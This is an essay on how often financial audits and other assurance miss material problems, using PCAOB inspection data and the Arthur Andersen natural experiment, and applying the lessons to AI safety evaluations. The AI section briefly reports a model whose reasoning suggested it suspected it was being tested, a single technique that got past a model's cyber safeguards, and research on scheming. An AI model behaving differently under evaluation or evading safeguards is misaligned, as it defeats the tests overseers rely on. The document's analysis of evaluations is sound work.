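# How often professional assurance misses material problems, and what that implies for AI safety evaluations

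## What assurance is and how a clean result can be wrong

Assurance is a checker's stated conclusion, based on evidence, about whether another party's claims meet a standard. An accounting firm gives assurance when it signs an opinion on a company's accounts, and a certifier gives it when it attests that a factory follows a safety standard. The people who rely on these conclusions usually cannot check the claims themselves. An investor, for example, cannot inspect a company's ledgers. Evaluators have recently begun doing similar work in artificial intelligence, testing powerful models and reporting how dangerous they are.

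All of these checkers are sometimes wrong, but "wrong" might mean that the checking was poor, that the checker missed a real problem, or that something that passed still has a problem. These have different rates, and people regularly quote one as if it were another.

### From claim to conclusion

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes rules for accountants worldwide. Its general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), requires every engagement to have at least three parties. The auditee is responsible for the thing being examined, the assessor examines it, and the users make decisions based on the assessor's conclusion. The assessor cannot also be the auditee or a user, but the auditee can hire the assessor and agree the terms. The parties do not all have to come from separate organisations. *The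 five elements*, by the accountancy body ICAEW, describes checks in which a company's board is the user and its managers are the auditee.

Assurance starts with a claim and a criterion for judging it. In a financial audit, the claim is the company's accounts, including its figures for revenue, debt and profit, and the criterion is the accounting rules for calculating those figures. Without a criterion, readers can interpret the conclusion however they like. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. The two measures could give different answers for the same customers, even if both companies report honestly.

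Then the assessor gathers evidence. An auditor inspects documents, recalculates totals, asks third parties to confirm balances, questions staff and repeats some of the company's own checks. Finally, the assessor writes a conclusion for the users. A clean result is a conclusion that the assessor found no material problem.

In some engagements, which accountants call direct engagements, the assessor also does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the assessor tests a claim that someone else has produced. AI evaluators do both kinds of work.

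### How sure, and about how much

Accountants offer two strengths of assurance. A financial audit gives the stronger one, called "reasonable" assurance. *AS 1000*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, describes it as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". The auditor then states a positive opinion that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects.

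"Limited" assurance takes less work than "reasonable" assurance, sometimes little more than questioning management and comparing figures. The assessor concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A casual reader could easily mistake this for reasonable assurance. How much comfort it gives depends on how thoroughly the assessor looked, which is why the IAASB expects a limited assurance report to summarise the procedures behind it.

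Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. Auditors test samples, rely on evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive, and use judgement at every stage. Neither standard-setter attaches a percentage to "reasonable", and the IAASB considers that practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. The profession therefore has no official error rate to hold auditors to, and anyone who wants to know how often they err has to estimate it from results.

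Auditors set out to find material errors, not every error. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11*, since renumbered AS 2105, requires the auditor to convert that test into a specified amount for the accounts as a whole.

If the materiality threshold is $5 million, the auditor sets a lower threshold for each account, because three undetected errors of $2 million would together exceed $5 million. Some items need a lower threshold for reasons other than size. A modest payment to a director's own business, for example, may matter more to investors than a larger error elsewhere. Accounts can therefore contain many errors and still receive a clean opinion, as long as the errors are small in total and not important for other reasons.

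### What AI safety evaluators do

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, to financial statements. The comparison works well for the claim being checked but less well for the criterion it is checked against, because AI has no settled counterpart to accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators often don't state what would count as a pass or a fail.

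The glossary to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is the broader judgement about whether the evidence as a whole supports a claim. Most evaluations test what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether the protections around it hold.

Tests of dangerous capabilities address the first. METR (2026), a non-profit, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish the bound. It relied instead on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate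 frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In accounting terms, this is much closer to limited assurance than to reasonable assurance.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* programme studies models that covertly pursue their own aims. OpenAI reports that in one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to expect that high scores might lead to a blocked release or to removal of the ability being tested. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, which makes the good result harder to interpret.

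In safeguard tests, evaluators attack the filters, monitors and refusals that developers build around a model. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a single technique that got the model to produce forbidden content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

Other work looks more like a conventional audit because the evaluator reviews an argument the developer has written. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of models acting on unintended goals, rests on eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and called their review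 "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and make redactions, but it redacted nothing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more information, including extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The result is clean on the first claim but not on the second, so anyone counting an evaluator's errors must first decide which claim they are checking.

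### Who does the evaluating

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI auditors by how closely they are tied to the developer: its own staff, outsiders it selects or pays, and outsiders independent of it, such as public bodies.

Internal evaluators generally have the most computing power and staff, and the best access. Among outside evaluators, METR is a non-profit. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It has raised money from investors and is building products to monitor AI agents alongside its evaluations. The UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, and both have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

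Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and rarely got more than a few weeks. They proposed four levels of AI assurance and placed the best existing work at the lowest, which they called limited assurance. Access has since widened in places. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A METR team has also begun to receive access resembling an employee's, under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

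### Five rates and what each one counts

Most confusion about error rates comes from the denominator, that is, from what the errors are a share *of*.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency rate | audits in which an inspector judged the auditor's work seriously inadequate | all inspected audits |
| Prevalence (p) | cases that contain a material problem before anyone checks | all cases |
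| Miss rate (m) | material problems that the assessor fails to report | all existing material problems |
| False alarm rate (f) | sound cases in which the assessor reports a problem | all sound cases |
| Remaining risk | cases that contain a material problem despite passing | all clean results |

Unlike the other measures, the deficiency rate describes the auditor's work rather than the outcome. A careless auditor can still reach a correct opinion if the company is honest, and a diligent one can be deceived by a good forgery. A deficiency rate of 30% therefore does not mean that 30% of the accounts were wrong, or that auditors missed 30% of the problems. Regulators publish deficiency rates because inspectors can read an auditor's files, whereas nobody has a list of undetected frauds.

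The other four fit together exactly. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either there is a problem and the assessor misses it, which happens in a share p·m of all cases, or there is no problem and the assessor raises no false alarm, which happens in a share (1−p)(1−f). Remaining risk is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

remaining risk = p·m / (p·m + (1−p)(1−f))

In an invented example, an assessor checks 1,000 organisations, of which 100 have a material problem. It misses two thirds of the problems and never raises a false alarm, so it catches 33 of the 100 and passes the other 67, along with all 900 sound organisations. Therefore, 67 of the 967 clean results are wrong, a remaining risk of about 7%.

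This assessor overlooks most of the problems it is there to find, yet 93% of its clean results are right, mainly because most of the organisations have no problem. Before any checking, an organisation picked at random has a 10% chance of having one, and a clean result lowers that chance by about three percentage points.

If the same assessor examines 1,000 organisations of which 500 have a problem, it passes 333 of those and all 500 sound ones, so 333 of its 833 clean results are wrong. The remaining risk is now 40%, although the assessor's miss rate has not changed. An assessor that missed only a tenth of the problems would still leave a remaining risk of 9% in this second group, which is higher than the weaker assessor's in the first. Users therefore cannot judge how far to trust a clean result from the miss rate alone.

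False alarms also make a clean result less informative. Suppose the assessor still misses two thirds of the problems but also flags a third of the sound organisations. It now passes two thirds of organisations whether or not they have a problem, so a clean result carries no information and the remaining risk equals the prevalence.

Auditors use a similar calculation. The IAASB breaks down the risk of a wrong conclusion into the chance that a material error arises, the chance that the auditee's own controls fail to stop it, and the chance that the assessor's procedures fail to detect it. The first two together give the prevalence, p, and the third is the miss rate, m. Multiplying them gives p·m, the share of *all* cases that end in an undetected problem. In the second group that share is 33%, but a clean result has a 40% chance of being wrong.

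A competent assessor may have a lower miss rate in the second group, since the standards require auditors to fit their procedures to the risks they have identified. But to bring the remaining risk in that group down to the 7% of the first, the assessor would have to cut its miss rate from two thirds to about 7%, which would take a great deal of extra effort.

By the same arithmetic, a good track record is less impressive than it looks when problems are rare. If only 1% of organisations have a problem, someone who signs every certificate without opening a file will be right 99% of the time.

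## What regulators find when they inspect financial audits

Of the five rates, the deficiency rate has the fullest public record, and the most detailed part of it comes from the United States. US law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies and publish a report on each inspection. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise.

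### One inspection, step by step

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) is a typical example. Inspectors chose 64 of Deloitte's audits, mostly of 2024 accounts. They picked 48 for risk, usually because they thought the accounts were more likely than most to contain a material error, and 12 at random. A separate "target team", which examines a few current topics, chose the other four. Its 2025 topics included audit work that firms had sent to offshore service centres.

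Inspectors review parts of an audit rather than repeating it, and concentrate on areas that are complex, large or often deficient. At Deloitte they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits, at inventory in 22, and at goodwill and other intangible assets in 15. They work from the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, without direct access to the company's managers or books. An inspector can therefore see that the auditor never tested a figure, but often can't tell whether the figure was wrong.

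The staff send the firm written comment forms about possible failings and then draft a report. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, describes what happens next in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The firm has 30 days to dispute the draft with the PCAOB's board, which can change it. After the board issues the final report, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review it. The SEC can refuse, and if it accepts, it considers only whether a finding was "arbitrary and capricious", so reversals should be rare. Because this process is confidential, outsiders cannot count the findings that were dropped between the draft and the published report.

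The published findings come in three groups. Part I.A lists audits in which the PCAOB judged that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Part I.B covers other breaches of auditing rules, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of independence rules. Only Part I.A counts towards the deficiency rate. The PCAOB also criticises firms' quality control systems, but it publishes those criticisms only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months.

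Three of Deloitte's 64 audits appeared in Part I.A, a deficiency rate of 5%. In one, Deloitte did not test any controls over the prices a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue. It still relied on the company's controls when deciding how many transactions to sample, so the sample was also too small. In another, Deloitte used a materials company's own report on customer discounts without checking the report's accuracy, although it had identified revenue as a fraud risk. In the third, a finance company recorded some revenue based on the date a contract took effect, and Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of those dates. The companies' figures may have been right in all three cases.

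The Part I.B findings were mostly less serious. Two audit reports did not state that the accounts included their notes. In another audit, however, Deloitte had not asked the audit committee, the directors who oversee the auditor, about fraud risks. Under Part I.C, inspectors found ten instances where an audit committee had not approved a service in advance. Deloitte also reported 110 possible independence breaches that it had found itself over 12 months, including 21 investments in audit clients that involved a member of an audit team. None of these findings or possible breaches affects the 5% figure.

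Within Part I.A, the PCAOB lists incorrect opinions separately. Deloitte had none, but the category covers only cases in which the inspection led to a correction of the accounts or a change in the auditor's opinion on the company's internal controls. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026) includes one such case, in which a company restated its accounts. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), a company also restated its accounts and PwC revised its opinion on the company's controls, but the PCAOB does not classify the original opinion as incorrect because the restatement was unrelated to the inspection.

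### Deficiency rates in the United States

The four largest audit firms, the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of US stock market value. The figures below for individual firms come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), and those for all firms come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

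| Share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |

The Big Four's combined rate was also 26% in 2022. No all-firm rate for 2025 appears to be public. The PCAOB announced the 2024 rate in March 2025, together with the large firms' reports, but its August 2026 notice for the next set only lists the reports (PCAOB, 2026).

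The six firms in the table had deficiencies in 39 of 312 audits in 2025, or 12.5%, but this is a poor substitute for an all-firm rate because small firms tend to do much worse. Among firms outside the global networks, the PCAOB reported a 2024 rate of 52% at the eight it inspects every year and 61% at those it inspects every three years. The all-firm rate weights each group of firms by the number of audits the PCAOB inspects in it, so inspecting more small firms would raise the rate even if no auditor did worse work. For someone who owns shares across the whole US market, the all-firm rate of 39% is far too pessimistic, because most of the money is in companies with Big Four auditors.

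Inspectors find faults in brokerage audits even more often. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that PCAOB staff found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024. The 2025 inspections covered 103 audits at 61 firms, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). The faulted audits failed to meet US standards in some way, which may be a lower bar for a finding than the one used in Part I.A.

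### Rates in other countries

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members every year about their inspections of the six largest audit networks. Regulators from 52 jurisdictions, including the UK, Canada and the US, took part in the latest round. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) reports that 292 of 836 inspected audits of listed companies (35%) had at least one finding. The rate was 47% in 2014, fell to 26% in 2022 and has risen every year since. The networks had agreed to cut the rate from 32% in 2023 to 24% by 2027.

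IFIAR's definition of a finding is broader than the PCAOB's for Part I.A. For the figures and disclosures in the accounts, a finding means that the auditor lacked enough evidence, or failed to identify or deal with a material or potentially material accounting error. For everything else, a finding is any departure from auditing standards that the national regulator reports as a significant deficiency. This includes failures to tell the audit committee what it should know, which the PCAOB would normally put in Part I.B.

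The recent rise in findings goes beyond missed paperwork. Regulators had findings about audit committee communications in 4% of the audits where they examined the subject in IFIAR's 2024 survey, and in 11% in the 2025 survey. The rate for accounting estimates, where a failure is more likely to matter to investors, also rose, from 16% to 22%. The rise does not seem to come from a change in which regulators answer the survey, since the 30 that reported in all three of the latest years account for 92% of the audits in the 2025 survey. Even so, IFIAR does not treat the survey as a measurement of audit quality, because the firms and audits that its members inspect differ from year to year.

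The Canadian Public Accountability Board, Canada's audit regulator, reports a "significant finding" when an auditor fails to apply professional standards to an item that is material to the company. According to Wealth Professional's *'Big Four' audit firms face significant regulator findings in Canadian inspections*, the board reported such findings in 16% of the Big Four files it inspected in 2025 (10 of 61), compared with 12% in 2024 and 16% in 2023. Two or three fewer files with findings would have brought the 2025 rate back to the 2024 level, so the year-to-year change means little.

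The figures of 8% in the US, 16% in Canada and 35% internationally rest on different definitions and selections and cover different periods, so they do not show that American auditors are the most careful. IFIAR's international figure generally covers inspection reports that regulators issued in the year to June 2025, while the PCAOB issued the reports behind the 8% in 2026.

### Why these are not rates for all audits

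Even within one country, the published rate does not measure how often auditors do inadequate work. The PCAOB warns that the audits it inspects are not a representative sample. Inspectors choose three quarters of the Big Four audits they review based on risk, which should push the rate up. But they read only part of each audit and will miss a serious gap in the rest, which pushes the rate down.

The random picks avoid the first of these biases. All of Deloitte's Part I.A audits in 2024 and 2025 came from the group that inspectors had chosen for risk, so none of its 24 random picks had a Part I.A deficiency. The true rate could still be above zero. If reviewing every Deloitte audit in the same way would turn up such a deficiency in 12% of them, the chance of drawing 24 clean audits in a row would be 0.88^24, or about 5%. This makes 12% the one-sided 95% upper limit, and rates much above it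 are hard to reconcile with the result.

That limit is weak because Deloitte's overall deficiency rate for the two years was 9%, so its random picks alone can't establish that the rate for all its audits is lower than the published one. A firmer answer requires the other firms' figures, which the PCAOB gives in its reports on PwC and BDO and in *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026). Each report gives the number of Part I.A audits that inspectors chose for risk. About three quarters of the rest were random picks, and the others were target team picks.

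| Audits with Part I.A deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four, chosen for risk | 47 of 171 (27%) | 45 of 192 (23%) | 19 of 192 (10%) |
| Big Four, random or target team | 12 of 59 (20%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |
| BDO and Grant Thornton, chosen for risk | 32 of 42 (76%) | 27 of 42 (64%) | 17 of 42 (40%) |
| BDO and Grant Thornton, random or target team | 8 of 15 (53%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

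Over the three years, inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 20% of the Big Four audits they had chosen for risk and in 10% of the others they inspected. The inspectors are evidently good at selecting weak audits, so the published rates overstate how common such audits are.

For 2025, we can approximate the deficiency rate for randomly picked audits alone. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and Grant Thornton had no deficient random picks. PwC had one deficient audit that inspectors had not chosen for risk, which could have been a random pick or a target team pick. BDO had two, but the target team had picked only one BDO audit, so at least one of the two was random. Across the six firms, between one and three of the 59 random picks were deficient, a rate of 2% to 5%, compared with the published 12.5%. For the Big Four alone, it was at most one in 48, with a statistical upper limit of just under 10%.

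BDO's results for 2023 are a useful exception. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 19 of the 22 audits they chose for risk and in six of the other seven, or 86% of each group. Six of those seven were picked at random, so at least five of the random picks were deficient. Six picks give only a rough estimate of the rate across all of BDO's audits, but a rate below 40% would be very unlikely to produce that result. Choosing the riskiest audits makes little difference to the deficiency rate when most of a firm's audits are deficient.

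Inspectors review only parts of each audit, and none of these figures corrects for that. If a randomly selected audit has no Part I.A deficiency, inspectors found nothing seriously wrong in the areas they reviewed. The deficiency rate would be higher if they reviewed every audit in full, but how much higher is unknown.

### The disputed fall in 2025

The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year, and EY's from 28% to 5%. The PCAOB was under heavy political pressure at the time. The House had passed a bill that would have abolished it, although the Senate removed that provision. The SEC replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Kramer suspects the low rates are due more to softer regulation than to better auditing.

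Kramer puts the odds of EY's improvement being due to chance at 1 in 6,000, and the odds for the Big Four together at 1 in 14,000. Strictly, these are the odds of seeing such a large fall in deficient audits if nothing had changed. A standard comparison of EY's 18 deficient audits out of 64 with its later 3 out of 64 gives a similar result, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Kramer accepts that the calculation can't show what did change, because better audits and more lenient inspectors would produce the same numbers.

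He also compares the Big Four's 2025 rate with the trend. If the decline since 2022 had continued at the same pace, the rate would have been 17%, or 14% if the line starts in 2023. The actual rate was 8%, about half of what he would have expected. This is a weak argument, because it extends a line through only two or three points and depends heavily on the starting year. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the Big Four's rate as 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021. Deloitte's was 4% in 2020, lower than in 2025. Against that longer record, 8% is still unusually good, but it looks more like a return to earlier levels than an unprecedented improvement.

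The reports offer little support for a more innocent explanation, that the inspectors changed what they looked at. The PCAOB reviewed 255 Big Four audits in 2024 and 256 in 2025, with almost the same split between risk-based, random and target team selections. It examined revenue in 179 of those audits in 2024 and 185 in 2025, and the share with Part I.A deficiencies in that area fell from 11% to 4%. The inspectors did not move to easier parts of the accounts, though they might have chosen easier companies within the risk-based group, which the reports would not show.

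The firms credit their own efforts. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and its assurance technology chief told CFO Dive that the firm had considered its previous rate unacceptable. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) summarises the possible reasons PCAOB staff gave for the smaller fall in 2024: more face-to-face work, better training, more resources and closer supervision. Kramer points out that the PCAOB published no such analysis with the 2025 results, although the improvement was twice as large.

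In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's trade body, welcomes the results as meaningful progress but warns against using them to rank firms or as a complete measure of audit quality. It adds that only one of the 312 audits led to a restatement. The warning is sound, and it implies that a low deficiency rate is no more reliable as a sign of good auditing than a high rate is as a sign of bad auditing.

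Kramer's most suggestive evidence is the dates on the reports. The previous year's Big Four reports were all dated February 26, 2025, and the PCAOB published them on March 31. The next set, published on August 13, 2026, was dated May 21 for Deloitte and KPMG, June 12 for PwC and July 22 for EY. Any time new board members needed to settle in would not explain why they were ready to approve two reports in May but not the others. Kramer thinks it more likely that firms objected to their drafts and the board removed some findings. He considers a successful appeal to the SEC less likely, because the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report while the appeal was pending, and none appeared.

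EY had the latest report and the largest improvement. Kramer notes that the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and he wants confirmation that they stayed out of any challenge the firm made, though he has no evidence that it made one. He calls the theory that officials whitewashed the findings "piling one speculation on top of another", but he thinks crediting the whole fall to simultaneous improvements at four firms is even more speculative.

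An earlier forecast by EY makes late intervention by the board a less convincing explanation for the drop in deficient audits. Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (October 1, 2025) reported that the firm expected a deficiency rate below 10%. The PCAOB's new chair did not take office until February 2026. A rate below 10% means at most six deficient audits out of 64, and the final number was three. If the forecast reflected what inspectors had told EY by then, the board removed at most about three audits from the list, while the total fell by 15. However, EY might have been counting on winning some objections.

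It is still possible that inspectors had already become more lenient in 2025, before any draft reached the board. Other inspection results don't settle the question. The rate rose slightly in Canada while it fell in the US, but the Canadian firms are legally separate and the number of files is small. On the other hand, BDO, Grant Thornton and the auditors of brokerages also improved in the US, which makes it less likely that regulators were favouring the largest and most influential firms.

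The most direct evidence would be the inspectors' comment forms and draft reports, which the law keeps from the public. But neither the law nor the PCAOB's rules stop a Big Four firm from showing its findings to a client's audit committee. Kramer suggests that committees ask what changed between the draft and the final report, and whether the firm requested the change. The answers would show whether the board removed findings, but not whether inspectors had stopped writing up problems they would have reported a year earlier. To find that out, someone would have to give the same audit files to inspectors working to the old standard and compare the results.

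## How many real problems financial audits miss

Measuring how many real problems auditors miss requires finding out which accounts were wrong. Deficiency rates don't measure this, because an auditor can reach the right conclusion despite careless work or be deceived despite careful work.

An auditor may draw a proper sample of sales, ask every customer in it to confirm the sale and file all the replies, yet still approve invented revenue because the customers were part of the fraud. An inspector reading that file would have no reason to fault the audit.

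Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, are more direct but incomplete evidence. As Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, pointed out in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*, companies don't restate errors that nobody finds. Some errors surface only when a new auditor reviews the accounts. The number of restatements is therefore a minimum for the number of wrong accounts, and researchers have to estimate the rest.

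### Incorrect opinions and restatements

Of the 312 audits that the PCAOB inspected at the six largest firms in 2025, only one led to a restatement, BDO's audit of a healthcare company. The company planned to sell some of its businesses and had to write them down to what it expected to receive after selling costs. For some of them, it broke accounting rules by valuing certain assets at less than zero, recording a loss larger than the businesses' entire book value, or both. The PCAOB found that BDO tested the company's reviews of these valuations but didn't notice that the reviews had failed, and then missed the error itself.

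An inspector could spot this error from the calculation alone. A forged contract would be much harder to spot from the auditor's files.

Restatement counts also leave out some of the problems auditors miss. Of the 88 BDO audits inspected from 2023 to 2025, four had incorrect opinions. In two, the company restated its accounts, and in the other two, only the opinion on its internal controls changed. PCAOB inspectors found no incorrect opinions at KPMG in 2025, but in each of the two previous years a KPMG client corrected an error by adjusting the old figures in a later filing, a milder step than a full restatement.

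Teitelbaum, who works for the Center for Audit Quality, covers a longer period in *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?* (2024). Between 2009 and 2022, the PCAOB inspected 4,668 audits by the US firms it inspects every year. It found 1,451 (31%) deficient, but only 37 of all the inspected audits (0.8%) led to a "Big R" restatement, in which a company tells investors not to rely on its earlier accounts. Even if all 37 were among the deficient audits, fewer than 3% of deficient audits led to one.

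Partial inspections led to a major restatement in 0.8% of the audits inspected. Teitelbaum concludes that inspections confirm the auditor's opinion the other 99% of the time, but the lack of a major restatement after a partial inspection is a much weaker result than confirmation. The 0.8% is best read as the minimum share of inspected audits that missed a real problem.

The trend in restatements has the same problem. US companies announced 858 in 2013 and 402 in 2022, according to Teitelbaum. Companies may have made fewer errors, or they and their auditors may have found fewer of them.

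Deficiencies do help predict misstated accounts to some extent. Constance, Lennox and Li (2025), in *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and future financial reporting quality*, found that audit firms with more deficiencies later had more misstatements across all their clients, including those whose audits the PCAOB had not inspected. At the Big Four, the only type of deficiency that predicted later misstatements was failing to understand the client's accounting procedures or policies. At other firms, weak testing of the figures and poor assessments of whether the client could stay in business also predicted them.

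In *PCAOB inspection of audit firms and client financial statement restatements*, Wang found that deficiencies involving a breach of accounting rules were more strongly linked to restatements of goodwill (the premium a company pays when it buys another business) than purely procedural deficiencies were. For revenue restatements, the type of deficiency made no difference.

An audit firm with many deficiencies is therefore likely to be less reliable than one with few, especially if its auditors did not understand their clients' accounting. But these associations do not show how many of the deficient audits missed a material problem, so nobody can convert a deficiency rate of 8% or 39% into a miss rate.

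### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

Estimating the miss rate requires a way to count problems that nobody found. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, provided one. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke that autumn, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems left by Andersen, and journalists and short-sellers were looking for similar scandals.

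Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) treated Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. In both groups they counted misconduct that had begun before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen to collapse, so companies could not have reduced their misconduct in anticipation of the extra scrutiny.

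Let p be the share of companies committing fraud, d the share of frauds that come to light under normal scrutiny, and e the share that come to light under the extra scrutiny. Then:

frauds exposed at other companies, as a share of those companies = p·d

frauds exposed at former Andersen clients, as a share of those clients = p·e

If fraud was equally common in both groups, dividing the first line by the second cancels p, which nobody can observe, and leaves d/e. If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then e is 1 and the ratio equals d, the share of frauds normally caught.

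Suppose fraud came to light at 6% of former Andersen clients and 2% of other companies. If the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed all their fraud, the true rate at other companies was also 6%, and a third of that fraud came to light. If the scrutiny exposed only half, the true rate was 12%, and a sixth of the fraud at other companies came to light. The ratio of the 2% rate to the 6% rate is therefore an upper bound on the share of fraud normally detected, provided that the exposed cases are real.

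The study applied this method to four kinds of misconduct:

| Measure | Cases exposed | Share normally caught, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged frauds that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement actions over accounting or auditing | 59 | 52% |

Pooling all four gives 38%. The study's preferred estimate, which pools only the auditor-exposed frauds and the restatements, is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). New auditors were well placed to find these problems, so the assumption that all of them were exposed is more plausible. It is less plausible for the shareholder lawsuits, some of which concern misconduct outside the accounts. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that its revenue depended on price-fixing.

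### How far to trust the one-third estimate

The ratio would be too low if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, but they looked no worse on eight measures of actual or likely fraud from 1998 to 2000. Earlier research had found more aggressive accounting among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, but a separate test on Texas companies also found no difference. Andersen's criminal conviction doesn't show that its clients were more dishonest, because the conviction was for obstruction of justice and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned it.

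The two groups also had similar rates of exposed misconduct from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients had faded. This supports the view that the groups were alike to begin with. It also suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed them sooner, fewer would have been left to find at the former Andersen clients afterwards.

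Two other imperfections probably make the estimate higher than the true share of fraud caught in ordinary times. About a quarter of the clients that left Andersen kept the same audit partner, who had moved to the new firm, so some old problems may have gone undetected. Scrutiny also rose at companies that Andersen had never audited, so their detection rate was probably above normal.

However, the upper bound could be too low if suspicion of Andersen's former clients led to extra accusations. A new auditor might insist on restating a borderline item it would have accepted from a long-standing client, and lawyers might find it easier to win a settlement from a company with a damaged reputation. If a third of the cases at former Andersen clients would not have counted as misconduct elsewhere, the true ratio would be 50% rather than 33%. The study excludes clerical restatements and frivolous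 lawsuits, which only partly solves this problem. Former Andersen clients also faced more SEC enforcement actions than other companies, even though officials had little to gain from pursuing a defunct auditor's clients, but that result is statistically weaker than the others.

The 29% figure comes closest to measuring what auditors themselves catch, but it is based on only 21 frauds.

### From detected fraud to all fraud

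We can estimate how common fraud is by dividing the rate of detected fraud by the detection rate. From 1998 to 2005, an average of 3.4% of large US companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing this by a detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% were committing fraud, with a 95% interval from 7% to 14%.

The study's best-known result, the 10% estimate, comes from dividing 3.4% by a detection rate of 0.33. The 3.4% is based on shareholder lawsuits, but the 0.33 is based on restatements and frauds that auditors helped to expose. Using the detection rate for lawsuits, 0.47, would give about 7%. Dyck and colleagues reasonably argue for the lower rate because the extra scrutiny was less likely to expose every fraud of this kind, but the 10% depends on that argument. The 3.4% also counts alleged frauds. The companies settled each case for at least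 $3 million, so no court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive.

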